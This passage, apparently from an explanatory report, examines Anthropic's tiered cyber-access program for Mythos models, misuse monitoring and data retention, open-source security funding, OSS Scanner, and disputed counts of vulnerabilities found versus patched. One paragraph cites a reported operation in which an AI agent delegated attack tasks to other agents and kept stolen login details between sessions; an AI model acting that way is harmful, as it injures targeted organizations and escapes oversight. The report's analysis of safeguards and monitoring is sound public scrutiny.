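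The maintainer could then ask Mythos 5.2 to find the flaw in CalRead and produce a doctored invitation that confirms it, since Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities. Turning the invitation into a tool that collects passwords from clinics would be exploit development, which requires Red Team Access.

That limit matters little to a maintainer who only needs to check a patch, but it is a bigger obstacle for an independent researcher who studies how attackers combine several browser flaws. Even an experienced researcher can't get Red Team Access without applying through an organization.

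Cost may be a problem too. Pro subscribers can use Mythos only by buying usage credits separately. At Anthropic's standard prices, a search that read a million tokens and wrote 50,000 would cost $10. The more expensive Max plan includes some use of Mythos, but Mythos and Fable together can take up no more than half of the weekly allowance.

The approval covers work on CalRead and flaws that the maintainer independently finds and reports in other software, but not paid work for a clinic. A second CalRead volunteer would have to apply separately, and the ID check may discourage maintainers who work under pseudonyms.

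### A small testing firm applies

A five-person company that tests the defenses of small hospitals would want Red Team Access so it could build exploits. It must apply from a Claude Enterprise or API account. As evidence, it would need only one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw that has a CVE number.

If the firm has no such credential, Anthropic asks for all of the following:

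- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

If only one of the five testers has a certification, the firm can't use this route, even if it has ten years of satisfied clients. It could instead earn a CVE credit by finding and reporting a flaw in published software, which might be quicker than training a second tester. Even complete evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

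The security controls could take more work than the paperwork. Staff must use company accounts on devices the company controls, so a freelancer couldn't use a personal laptop. The company also needs background checks and limits on where its computers can send data. Applicants attest to these controls, so Anthropic relies at least partly on their word.

Anthropic aims to finish the review in two weeks. The firm would then need separate approval to use its access on clients' systems, which takes about another week. The hospitals would wait at least three weeks, and probably longer, because Red Team reviews are running late. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime.

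A company with its own red team must instead prove that it has an established security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An authorized test and a crime may involve identical requests, so a classifier can't determine from a prompt whether a test was approved.

### Specialized Access and the US government

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a critical system isn't enough to qualify. For example, a power company's security staff would normally get Defense Access, while a team that attacks the grid's control systems to find weaknesses might qualify for Specialized Access.

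Anthropic confirmed in October that Glasswing's members get this tier for current models without a new review. Apple, one of the first partners, could therefore have access intended for testing power grids and flight systems, while a newly approved electricity company has only Defense Access. The exemption lets organizations that already used Mythos with its cyber safeguards lifted keep those abilities, but it also preserves the advantage of those Anthropic chose first. It is unclear whether the limit of 25 users applies to them, since their existing access continues on its old terms.

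Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes joint vetting with the government for this tier. Anthropic's rules do not mention such a review for the other two tiers. The Spanish water company that had no list of requirements to meet in the summer can now apply for Defense Access under published rules.

Anthropic could still refuse an organization because of where the organization operates. It considers whether somebody might divert the model's abilities to another use, and whether a government could force a member to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

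### Why Anthropic keeps members' data

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Defense members still have filters, which blocked 46 of the 50 attack tasks. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore exaggerated what these members get when it described security specialists as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for models without filters.

Retained data can reveal patterns that are not visible in a single request. An attacker might ask in turn for three things that could each have an innocent purpose: a list of a clinic's staff, a message about a missed parcel, and a program that checks whether passwords work.

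*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organizations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's alternative for organizations that can't hand over their data, was in public beta by late November. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported its introduction in early September.

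The prompts and answers stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across requests. If it finds one, it creates a report, with none of the prompts or answers in it, for the customer's security team. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, according to Pogorelec.

This is better for privacy but removes a check, because only the customer's staff can read a suspicious conversation in full. They have a strong incentive to act if a thief has taken over an account or an agent has exceeded its instructions. If the customer's security team is dishonest, Anthropic has to rely on the automated monitoring.

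### Amazon Bedrock and GovCloud

In August, neither Amazon Bedrock nor Google's equivalent service offered the program. Google's cloud now offers all three tiers. But Bedrock still lacks human review of safety flags, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention or, once available to them, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Even so, Anthropic used Bedrock for its first release of Mythos in AWS GovCloud (US), a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) that verified public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 there. They still have to apply through the Cyber Verification Program.

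GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military technology. For example, a contractor that maintains software for a military aircraft could use Mythos, running on servers that US citizens operate, to search that software for flaws. Approval isn't certain, though, because Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve the military, as this contractor might.

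Anthropic supports the release with an example from Booz Allen, a consulting firm that took part in the earlier limited program. One analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Booz Allen estimates that a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. The estimate is about the speed of the review, not how many flaws the firm repaired.

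### Stricter logins from 15 December

Until 15 December 2026, Defense members can use any kind of multi-factor login, such as a password followed by a code from a phone. After that they will need a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key. An analyst can be tricked into typing a phone code into a fake page, but a security key works only on the genuine site.

Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access and will require programs to use temporary credentials instead. At present, a member who accidentally publishes a key could give a stranger access to the less restricted model for up to seven days.

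Anthropic's instructions about keys for Red Team Access are inconsistent. The application checklist allows keys that members replace every seven days, but the setup guide for API accounts requires administrators to turn keys off. Organizations that joined before October keep their old security requirements for their existing access.

### Delays, refusals and discretion

Anthropic aimed to decide applications within two business days before October, and within seven when the new program started. The target for Defense Access has since fallen to two days, but Red Team applicants face a target of two weeks and further delays, which Anthropic attributes to high demand.

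Under the old rules, Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Under the current rules, rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, an unsigned blog post, approved of the three tiers but worried that they made Anthropic the judge of responsible security research. The author called this unavoidable but "still a lot of discretion", and also described data retention as surveillance. The post gives no example of an unfair refusal, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic has abused its position.

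Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic says it wants to reach as many defenders as it responsibly can, but has to consider what an organization does, whether Anthropic can verify the organization's identity, and how well the organization protects its systems.

Anthropic probably needs some discretion over who joins. If meeting the published requirements guaranteed entry, a criminal group could buy an old company, hire two certified testers and get Red Team Access. But an honest testing firm that Anthropic rejects by mistake may lose clients to approved competitors while it waits to apply again.

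## What is the $35 million for open-source software meant to do?

Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund to help open-source projects patch their flaws and avoid new ones. The $35 million is in Claude credits, which can pay for a lot of scanning and patch-writing but not for the people who have to check the results.

### Why open source has its own fund

Much of the world's software contains open-source components that somebody else maintains. A bank might use hundreds of them, and in the CalRead example, several thousand clinics depend on one volunteer. A company that sells software can spend some of its income on security staff, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers, or on nonprofit foundations that may lack the staff to defend their code.

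AI has given maintainers more work, and *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the problem has changed. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because there were so many poor AI-written submissions. Since the spring, more of the reports have described real flaws, which maintainers can't ignore. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

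### What the fund pays for

The credits go to organizations that help maintainers, so a volunteer may not have to run the model. For example, a foundation that supports medical software might use a grant to scan CalRead and 50 similar libraries, then offer each maintainer a tested patch.

Anthropic wants the grants to serve three purposes. The most immediate is fixing existing flaws in widely used projects. For CalRead, Claude could write the missing length check, create a test invitation and adapt the patch to older versions that some clinics still run.

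Grants can also pay for automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy. The foundation might build a system that scans CalRead after every change and tests a patch for any flaw it finds. If it published the system, the maintainers of an email library could adapt it instead of building their own, although they would still need to pay for the model.

The most ambitious goal is to make software resistant to whole classes of attack, for instance by rewriting it in a *memory-safe* language. If CalRead is written in C, the language doesn't stop it from reading past the end of a title. Rust, a memory-safe language, normally checks each read against the title's real length. The doctored invitation might crash a Rust version of CalRead, but it wouldn't expose other patients' appointments. Rust would also protect against similar mistakes that nobody has found yet.

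A new language wouldn't fix everything. The clinics' booking site was written in Python, which is also memory-safe, and still had an SQL injection flaw. Rewriting old code in Rust can also introduce mistakes, and CalRead's volunteer would have to know the language well enough to maintain the result.

In August, Anthropic promised to name the first recipients within weeks. A web search on 6 December 2026, more than 15 weeks later, found no named recipients and no published results. Anthropic's *Security* news page had no entry on them either, but it also omits the August announcement, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that no grants exist.

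### What donated scanning did for Apache

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* suggests what a large grant could do. In August the foundation, a nonprofit that supports many widely used open-source projects, scanned 230 of its code repositories with Mythos 5 in three days. Anthropic donated the capacity through Project Glasswing, and Apache doesn't describe the donation as a grant from the new fund.

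Much of the work came before the scans, when volunteers from 75 projects wrote threat models describing what each program trusts, what it leaves to the people who run it and which problems are out of scope. Apache's security team then checked each threat model against the code. Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because Mythos didn't have to rediscover decisions the project had already explained. The threat models also reduced the number of irrelevant findings.

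Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Apache prioritized the flaws that mattered most in real use, so a severe flaw in code that nobody can reach might rank low. The projects' volunteers then had to assess the findings and fix the flaws. Apache reported few false positives but didn't publish how many flaws were found or fixed, so its account is better evidence of how to organize such a project than of how much safer the software became.

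### What credits can't buy

At the $50 per scan used in the earlier example, $35 million would pay for 700,000 scans, although scanning a large codebase can cost far more. People can't check results nearly as fast as scans can produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 suspected flaws in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

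Credits can reduce the work of checking reports, since a model can reproduce a crash, merge duplicates and test a patch. An organization with staff can reduce it further. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. That is an average of 16 or 17 per project, which a small team might manage.

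Some decisions still need a person who knows the software. CalRead's maintainer has to judge whether rejecting an invitation with the wrong length would break calendars that clinics use, then release the new version and answer questions about it. As TNW put it, "Credits are not maintainers". TNW also noted that reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act would begin on 11 September. Under those rules, organizations that support open-source projects must now report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but face no penalties if they don't.

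Before August, Anthropic had given $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations. The credit fund's face value is almost nine times as large, but providing the credits probably costs Anthropic less than $35 million. Recipients can spend the credits only on Claude, so unlike cash, they can't pay for a maintainer's time.

A larger cash effort began in March, before Mythos Preview came out. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports Linux and many other open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for audits and places security experts within projects, and it had already made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million.

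AWS gave $2.5 million. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the seven donors represent five corporate groups, and five contributions of that size would total exactly $12.5 million. If Anthropic gave an equal share, that money may be counted in both the $12.5 million and Anthropic's $4 million.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said in the March announcement, "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He valued OpenSSF because it can help overworked maintainers process the reports. That help is closer to what CalRead's volunteer lacks than money or scans are.

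### Akrites and Gold Eagle

Anthropic has also supported two joint efforts to coordinate repairs, Akrites and Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June 2026. It was one of at least five industry projects announced between May and July to speed up the repair of open-source software.

Gold Eagle is a US government program that began in July. The White House described it as a system for receiving and patching vulnerabilities, built with the government's existing powers and resources. The planned "vulnerability clearinghouse" would serve open-source software and American critical infrastructure companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies should take part.

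A clearinghouse could help with the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about. If ten hospitals found the same flaw in CalRead, the clearinghouse could combine their findings into one report. It would be even more useful if it could also find someone to write the patch. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Chainguard has an interest in saying this because it runs one of the five industry projects, but the remark suggests that even wealthy organizations don't have enough people to fix the flaws they find.

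### The Cyber Mission

On 8 October Anthropic started the Cyber Mission, which it called a long-term commitment to securing widely used systems. Anthropic said Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, but acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The mission began with OSS Scanner for open-source projects and a program for critical infrastructure.

The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program focuses on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as a water company's pumps. It provides models, threat research and on-site engineers. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists 11 partner companies, including Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialize in industrial security, and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. Anthropic had already offered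 models and technical support to more than half of the US states. It plans to work with a few providers first to learn which methods are practical.

On-site engineers matter because a water company often can't install a patch right away. It may have to wait until it can safely stop a pump, and some old equipment can't be patched at all. Anthropic says AI can't fix many of the things that make such systems hard to defend.

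In the long term, Anthropic wants to automate most triage and patching and develop new security designs and coding standards. If it succeeds, credits could be used for more of the work that people do now.

### How OSS Scanner works

Some maintainers asked Anthropic for everything its models had found in their software, including unchecked findings, and Anthropic sent out nearly 5,000 reports this way, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*. The OSS Scanner service grew out of these requests and now offers such reports to any project that Anthropic accepts. It follows the example of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs.

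Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service favors established projects that many others depend on or that handle data from strangers. CalRead might qualify on both counts. Its maintainer would apply through GitHub with a contact address and a file of instructions for building the program. Anthropic would check by hand that the applicant was a core maintainer. The maintainer could also explain which inputs to distrust, how to rate severity and which patches would be useful.

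The scan runs without internet access, and AI agents cross-check the findings. The maintainer then gets a bundle of reports by email, each explaining a suspected flaw and giving a way to reproduce it. Where possible, a report also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and suggests a patch. Later scans look for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. Anthropic sets no fixed schedule for them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that the frequency depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

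The main difference from Anthropic's ordinary reports is that no person checks the findings first:

| | Ordinary reports | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects | Those Anthropic chooses to scan | Those that apply and that Anthropic accepts |
| Who checks findings before they are sent | Outside security firms | AI agents |
| What maintainers receive | Confirmed flaws, with the most serious given priority | Everything that passes the agents' check |
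| Deadline before publication | 90 days, with shorter targets from January 2027 | None, unless Anthropic later confirms the flaw |

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes the work such an email can create. Curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November its team received reports of 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg used a script and "lots of manual fiddling" to turn the 45 into separate entries on GitHub, and spread them over several days to spare the team. The maintainers assessed each one and confirmed only five as vulnerabilities, though most of the others were real bugs.

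Stenberg found the reports far too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so minor.

Curl made its entries public under its own policy for minor flaws. According to Cornelißen, the service's terms require maintainers to keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw. It is unclear whether Anthropic made an exception for curl.

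Unchecked reports are less of a burden when they come with proof. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, said an engineer can verify a report right away if it includes a working exploit. A project with paid security staff may well prefer getting 40 reports of mixed quality quickly to getting five slowly.

The service probably wouldn't suit CalRead's volunteer, because Anthropic says it built it for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen objects that this helps the projects that need it least, while a library that two people maintain after work has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. The Defender Advantage Fund could narrow that gap if some grants went to organizations whose staff check findings for small projects.

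Cornelißen also criticizes the terms, which make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000. Such terms are normal for a free service, but they leave a volunteer to deal with the consequences if a bad patch breaks the clinics' booking servers.

The lack of a deadline is fair to maintainers who never asked for a particular finding, but a serious flaw could go unread among dozens of trivial ones, with no date set for telling the public. Anthropic can start a 90-day deadline by having someone confirm the flaw, but it created OSS Scanner because it had too few people to do that.

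## How many of the flaws found have been fixed?

By 2 November 2026, open-source maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported to them, or about one in eight. Most of the flaws found through Project Glasswing, however, are in the partners' own software, and outsiders can't count how many of those have been fixed.

Glasswing's partners search their own code and usually repair it without telling anyone. Anthropic searches open-source projects, reports flaws to their maintainers and keeps a public record. Articles about Glasswing often mix the two efforts, but the number of open-source repairs doesn't show how many of the partners' 129,000 flaws have been fixed.

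### Flaws in the partners' own software

On 22 May, about six weeks after the program began, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, of any severity, for April to July. Its own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. According to The Hacker News, more than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical. The May figure of 10,000 counted only serious flaws, so it is better compared with the 33,000, which also includes Anthropic's own findings.

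The partner total comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic therefore called it a likely undercount and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher". If "impact" here means the number of flaws, the true partner total would be at least 645,000.

Readers can't check the factor of five because Anthropic's explanation, as The Hacker News quotes it, doesn't include the number of replies. That factor would make sense if, say, 40 of 200 partners had replied and the other 160 had found just as many flaws each. The real total could be lower, because about 150 partners joined only in June and the government's order cut off their access to Mythos 5 that same month, so most of them had little time to search before the end of July. Partners with impressive results may also have been more eager to reply. But a few very large software companies missing from the survey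 could raise the total a great deal.

Calling a count of discoveries "impact" is also generous. For open-source flaws, Anthropic says on its dashboard that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings. There seems to be no count of patches for the partners.

The partners have probably fixed a much larger share of their flaws than open-source maintainers have, although no published figure confirms it. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws found in Firefox in one release. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times as many patches as usual in a single release, according to Anthropic's May update, and Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing for some time. Claude Security's customers, using Opus 4.7, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, when Anthropic knew of only 97 patches in open-source projects. Anthropic said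 this was largely because a company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign an engineer to fix it the same day.

### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

On its dashboard, Anthropic tracks the flaws it has found in open-source software from discovery to patch. In May, when Coopersmith recorded some of the first figures, Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 projects. By November, it had reported flaws to 680.

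| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

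The May dashboard covered only Mythos Preview, while the November one includes other Claude models, so the growth doesn't measure the work of Mythos alone.

The largest drop comes before any maintainer is involved. In November, outside firms had yet to check 31,590 candidates, 83% of the total. Between the two dates they checked about 27 a day, while Claude added about 91. At the firms' pace, clearing the backlog would take more than three years, even if Claude found nothing new. The real workload is smaller, because some candidates are duplicates and some went straight to maintainers.

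Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that were checked this way first. Some of the other confirmed findings repeat known flaws and don't need a report, but Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

How bad the repair record looks depends on the denominator:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
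| How much of what Claude flagged has the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger? | 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% |
| How much of what Claude flagged has a known patch? | 629 of 37,966 | 1.7% |
| How much of what maintainers heard about has a known patch? | 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% |

The percentages based on 37,966 measure the whole process, including Anthropic's backlog. They are a poor measure of maintainers' work, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. If Claude found the CalRead flaw in June and nobody had checked the finding by November, the flaw would lower the first two percentages even though the volunteer had done nothing wrong.

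The 12.4% is a fairer measure of the maintainers' response, but it probably makes them look slower than they are. It includes reports that Anthropic sent only days before the count. Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist and will never be patched. Anthropic can also miss a patch if the project doesn't announce it.

A better measure would be the share of reports at least 90 days old that have led to a patch. The published totals allow only a rough limit. If all 629 patches had fixed flaws that Anthropic reported by 22 May, 39% of those 1,596 reports would have led to a patch. Excluding reports that later turned out to be duplicates would raise the percentage, but many of the patches must have been for newer reports, and excluding those would lower it.

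Anthropic also warns that its patch count doesn't show how many people have installed the updates. The CalRead flaw would count as patched even if half the clinics never installed the fix.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has published the most detailed criticism. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure".

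The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of 7,349 findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic reveals a finding, its entry contains little more than dates, severity ratings and a *hash*, a kind of fingerprint computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Readers can't tell from a hash alone which program has the flaw, although VulnCheck describes all 7,349 findings as "made public".

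The ledger lists 217 entries as "fixed", while the dashboard counts 629. Both numbers are accurate, but they count different things. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checks VulnCheck's figures and explains that the dashboard's number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so the reason for the gap isn't certain, but it is probably timing. Anthropic waits weeks after a patch before sharing full details, and the ledger names a project only when the disclosure window closes. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, traced the 202 entries then marked as fixed to 113 projects, which suggests Anthropic had already revealed those flaws. If "fixed" means patched and revealed, the other 412 patched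 flaws would still be listed under a different status. Garrity noticed the mismatch at the time and suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without enough review.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Over about the same period, the dashboard's patch count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Repairs have continued, though slowly compared with the rate of discovery.

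VulnCheck's research also suggests that more than 217 of the flaws have been fixed. Garrity used the ledger, public advisories and changes to the Linux kernel to find 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and projects usually publish a CVE record when a fix is available. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since one flaw can have two CVE numbers and Anthropic's researchers may have found some of the flaws outside this program. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

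### What the duplicates mean

VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November. Garrity thought this confirmed an earlier warning that others would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's findings sat in a queue.

Anthropic's glossary gives "duplicate" a different meaning. In the ledger, it means that two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug. If Claude reached CalRead's faulty line once while examining meeting titles and again while examining confirmation messages, Anthropic would mark one entry as a duplicate and keep the other. If an outsider had already reported the flaw, Anthropic would normally mark its own entry as withdrawn. The ledger has 419 withdrawn entries, but that status also covers retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details.

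The duplicates therefore don't show that outsiders found the flaws first, but they support VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers, because Anthropic says many of them were findings it had already reported. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by 8 October, but the dashboard showed only 3,225 of them on 2 November, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Roughly a third of the reports appear to have been repeats or mistakes.

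Garrity was right to warn about rediscovery, though the duplicates are poor evidence for it. By September, the ledger listed 18 revealed flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic said that independent rediscovery was becoming more common.

### What does a 94.2% true positive rate measure?

Outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they checked, which gives Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2%. In May it was 90.8%.

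The rate describes only the 17% of candidates that the firms have checked. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rest may be weaker, and the rate does not show that about 35,800 of the 37,966 candidates are real. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) makes a similar mistake by treating all 5,276 entries in the ledger, after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, as validated flaws. Anthropic reported more than 3,000 of them without an outside check.

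Anthropic also counts duplicates as valid. If a firm confirmed the CalRead flaw in two separate findings, both would count as true positives, although the maintainer had only one line to fix. A bug also counts if the maintainer won't fix it, perhaps because it affects code that nobody can normally reach.

VulnCheck finds it odd that the rate rose while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The two are consistent under Anthropic's definition, because a duplicate of a real bug still counts as real. That definition is reasonable for judging whether Claude reports bugs that don't exist, but it is much less useful to a maintainer, who wants to know how many new security flaws a batch of 100 reports will contain.

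### Curl's 45 reports

The curl project's experience with OSS Scanner gives a partial answer, though curl is unusually well tested. When VulnCheck published its criticism, the curl project had posted 34 of the 45 suspected vulnerabilities that the service had sent. Of those 34, the maintainers had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, and they had yet to assess nine.

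Stenberg's final count was five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, three identified no real problem, and one recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

In total, 91% of the reports described a real problem, close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The other 80% described ordinary bugs that Claude had mistaken for security flaws. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Among reports that curl had received from other sources earlier in the year, about 43% turned out to be ordinary bugs.

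The 94.2% rate comes from the verdicts of outside firms, which don't review OSS Scanner reports, so these results don't disprove it, though VulnCheck implies they might. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 flaws as low severity and one as medium. Curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the number it confirmed.

Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl in the spring, but other AI tools had already examined the code. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek quotes Stenberg's conclusion that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing".

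Since then, Anthropic has found a far more serious flaw in curl. Its researcher Luna Tong used OSS Scanner to discover that a malicious server could exploit a mistake in how curl handles interrupted uploads. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the computer sending the file. Stenberg described it as one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time and praised the report.

An attack would be difficult because the upload would have to be about 135 kilobytes and the attacker would need to know how the victim's copy of curl arranged its memory. The most likely result was a crash, so the curl project rated the flaw high rather than critical. It fixed the flaw in version 8.23.0. This flaw counts as one finding, the same as each of the five minor ones, although it probably mattered more to curl's users than those five combined.

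### How serious are the flaws?

Claude is less reliable at rating the severity of bugs than at spotting them. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

The results look better in the dashboard's November comparison, where Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which leaves out many that a firm rejected. The firms also agreed much less often when Claude rated a flaw as critical. Of those 302 flaws, they rated 170 (56%) as critical and most of the others as high.

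Maintainers disagree with Claude about severity more than the firms do. Garrity found in September that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic replies on its dashboard that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude can't access when it rates a flaw. For example, CalRead's volunteer might rate the leak low because most clinics' booking servers reject long titles.

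Maintainers' ratings are probably the best guide to how much a flaw matters in practice, but they aren't neutral either. Stenberg says he intends to decline more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users, partly to keep the workload manageable. Maintainers also tend to publish a rating only when they issue an advisory, so the comparison leaves out many reports.

VulnCheck makes another argument that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. Of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have used. One was an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, software for publishing websites, and the other let attackers forge a login session in Rejetto HTTP File Server.

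Only two of the 442 flaws are known to have been exploited, but this is weak evidence that the rest were harmless. Some attacks go unnoticed, and coordinated disclosure is meant to get a patch out before attackers learn of a flaw, so few flaws should be exploited if it works. A rate this low may also be normal. SecurityWeek noted in the spring that there were no public reports of attackers using any of curl's 188 published vulnerabilities, although curl runs on billions of devices.

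Garrity also points out that the 442 make up only about 0.5% of the CVE records published in 2026, which suggests that Mythos doesn't dominate the discovery of flaws. The figure doesn't cover all of Glasswing's work, because it leaves out flaws that partners fixed without publishing a record or crediting Anthropic.

VulnCheck benefits from attention to its vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its post ends with an advertisement for its products. This may explain the harsh tone, but Garrity's list of CVE records is public, so anyone can check it. The main weakness is how VulnCheck interprets Anthropic's categories, especially "fixed" and "duplicate". VulnCheck's broader point is that Claude finds flaws much faster than people repair them, and Anthropic has said the same since May. Anthropic hadn't responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article came out.

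### Why repairs are slow

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects had probably fixed flaws without an advisory, and maintainers were already overloaded. The window has now passed for the reports Anthropic had sent at that point.

Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure was probably too low, because it left out the slower repairs that weren't finished yet. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had been patched by then.

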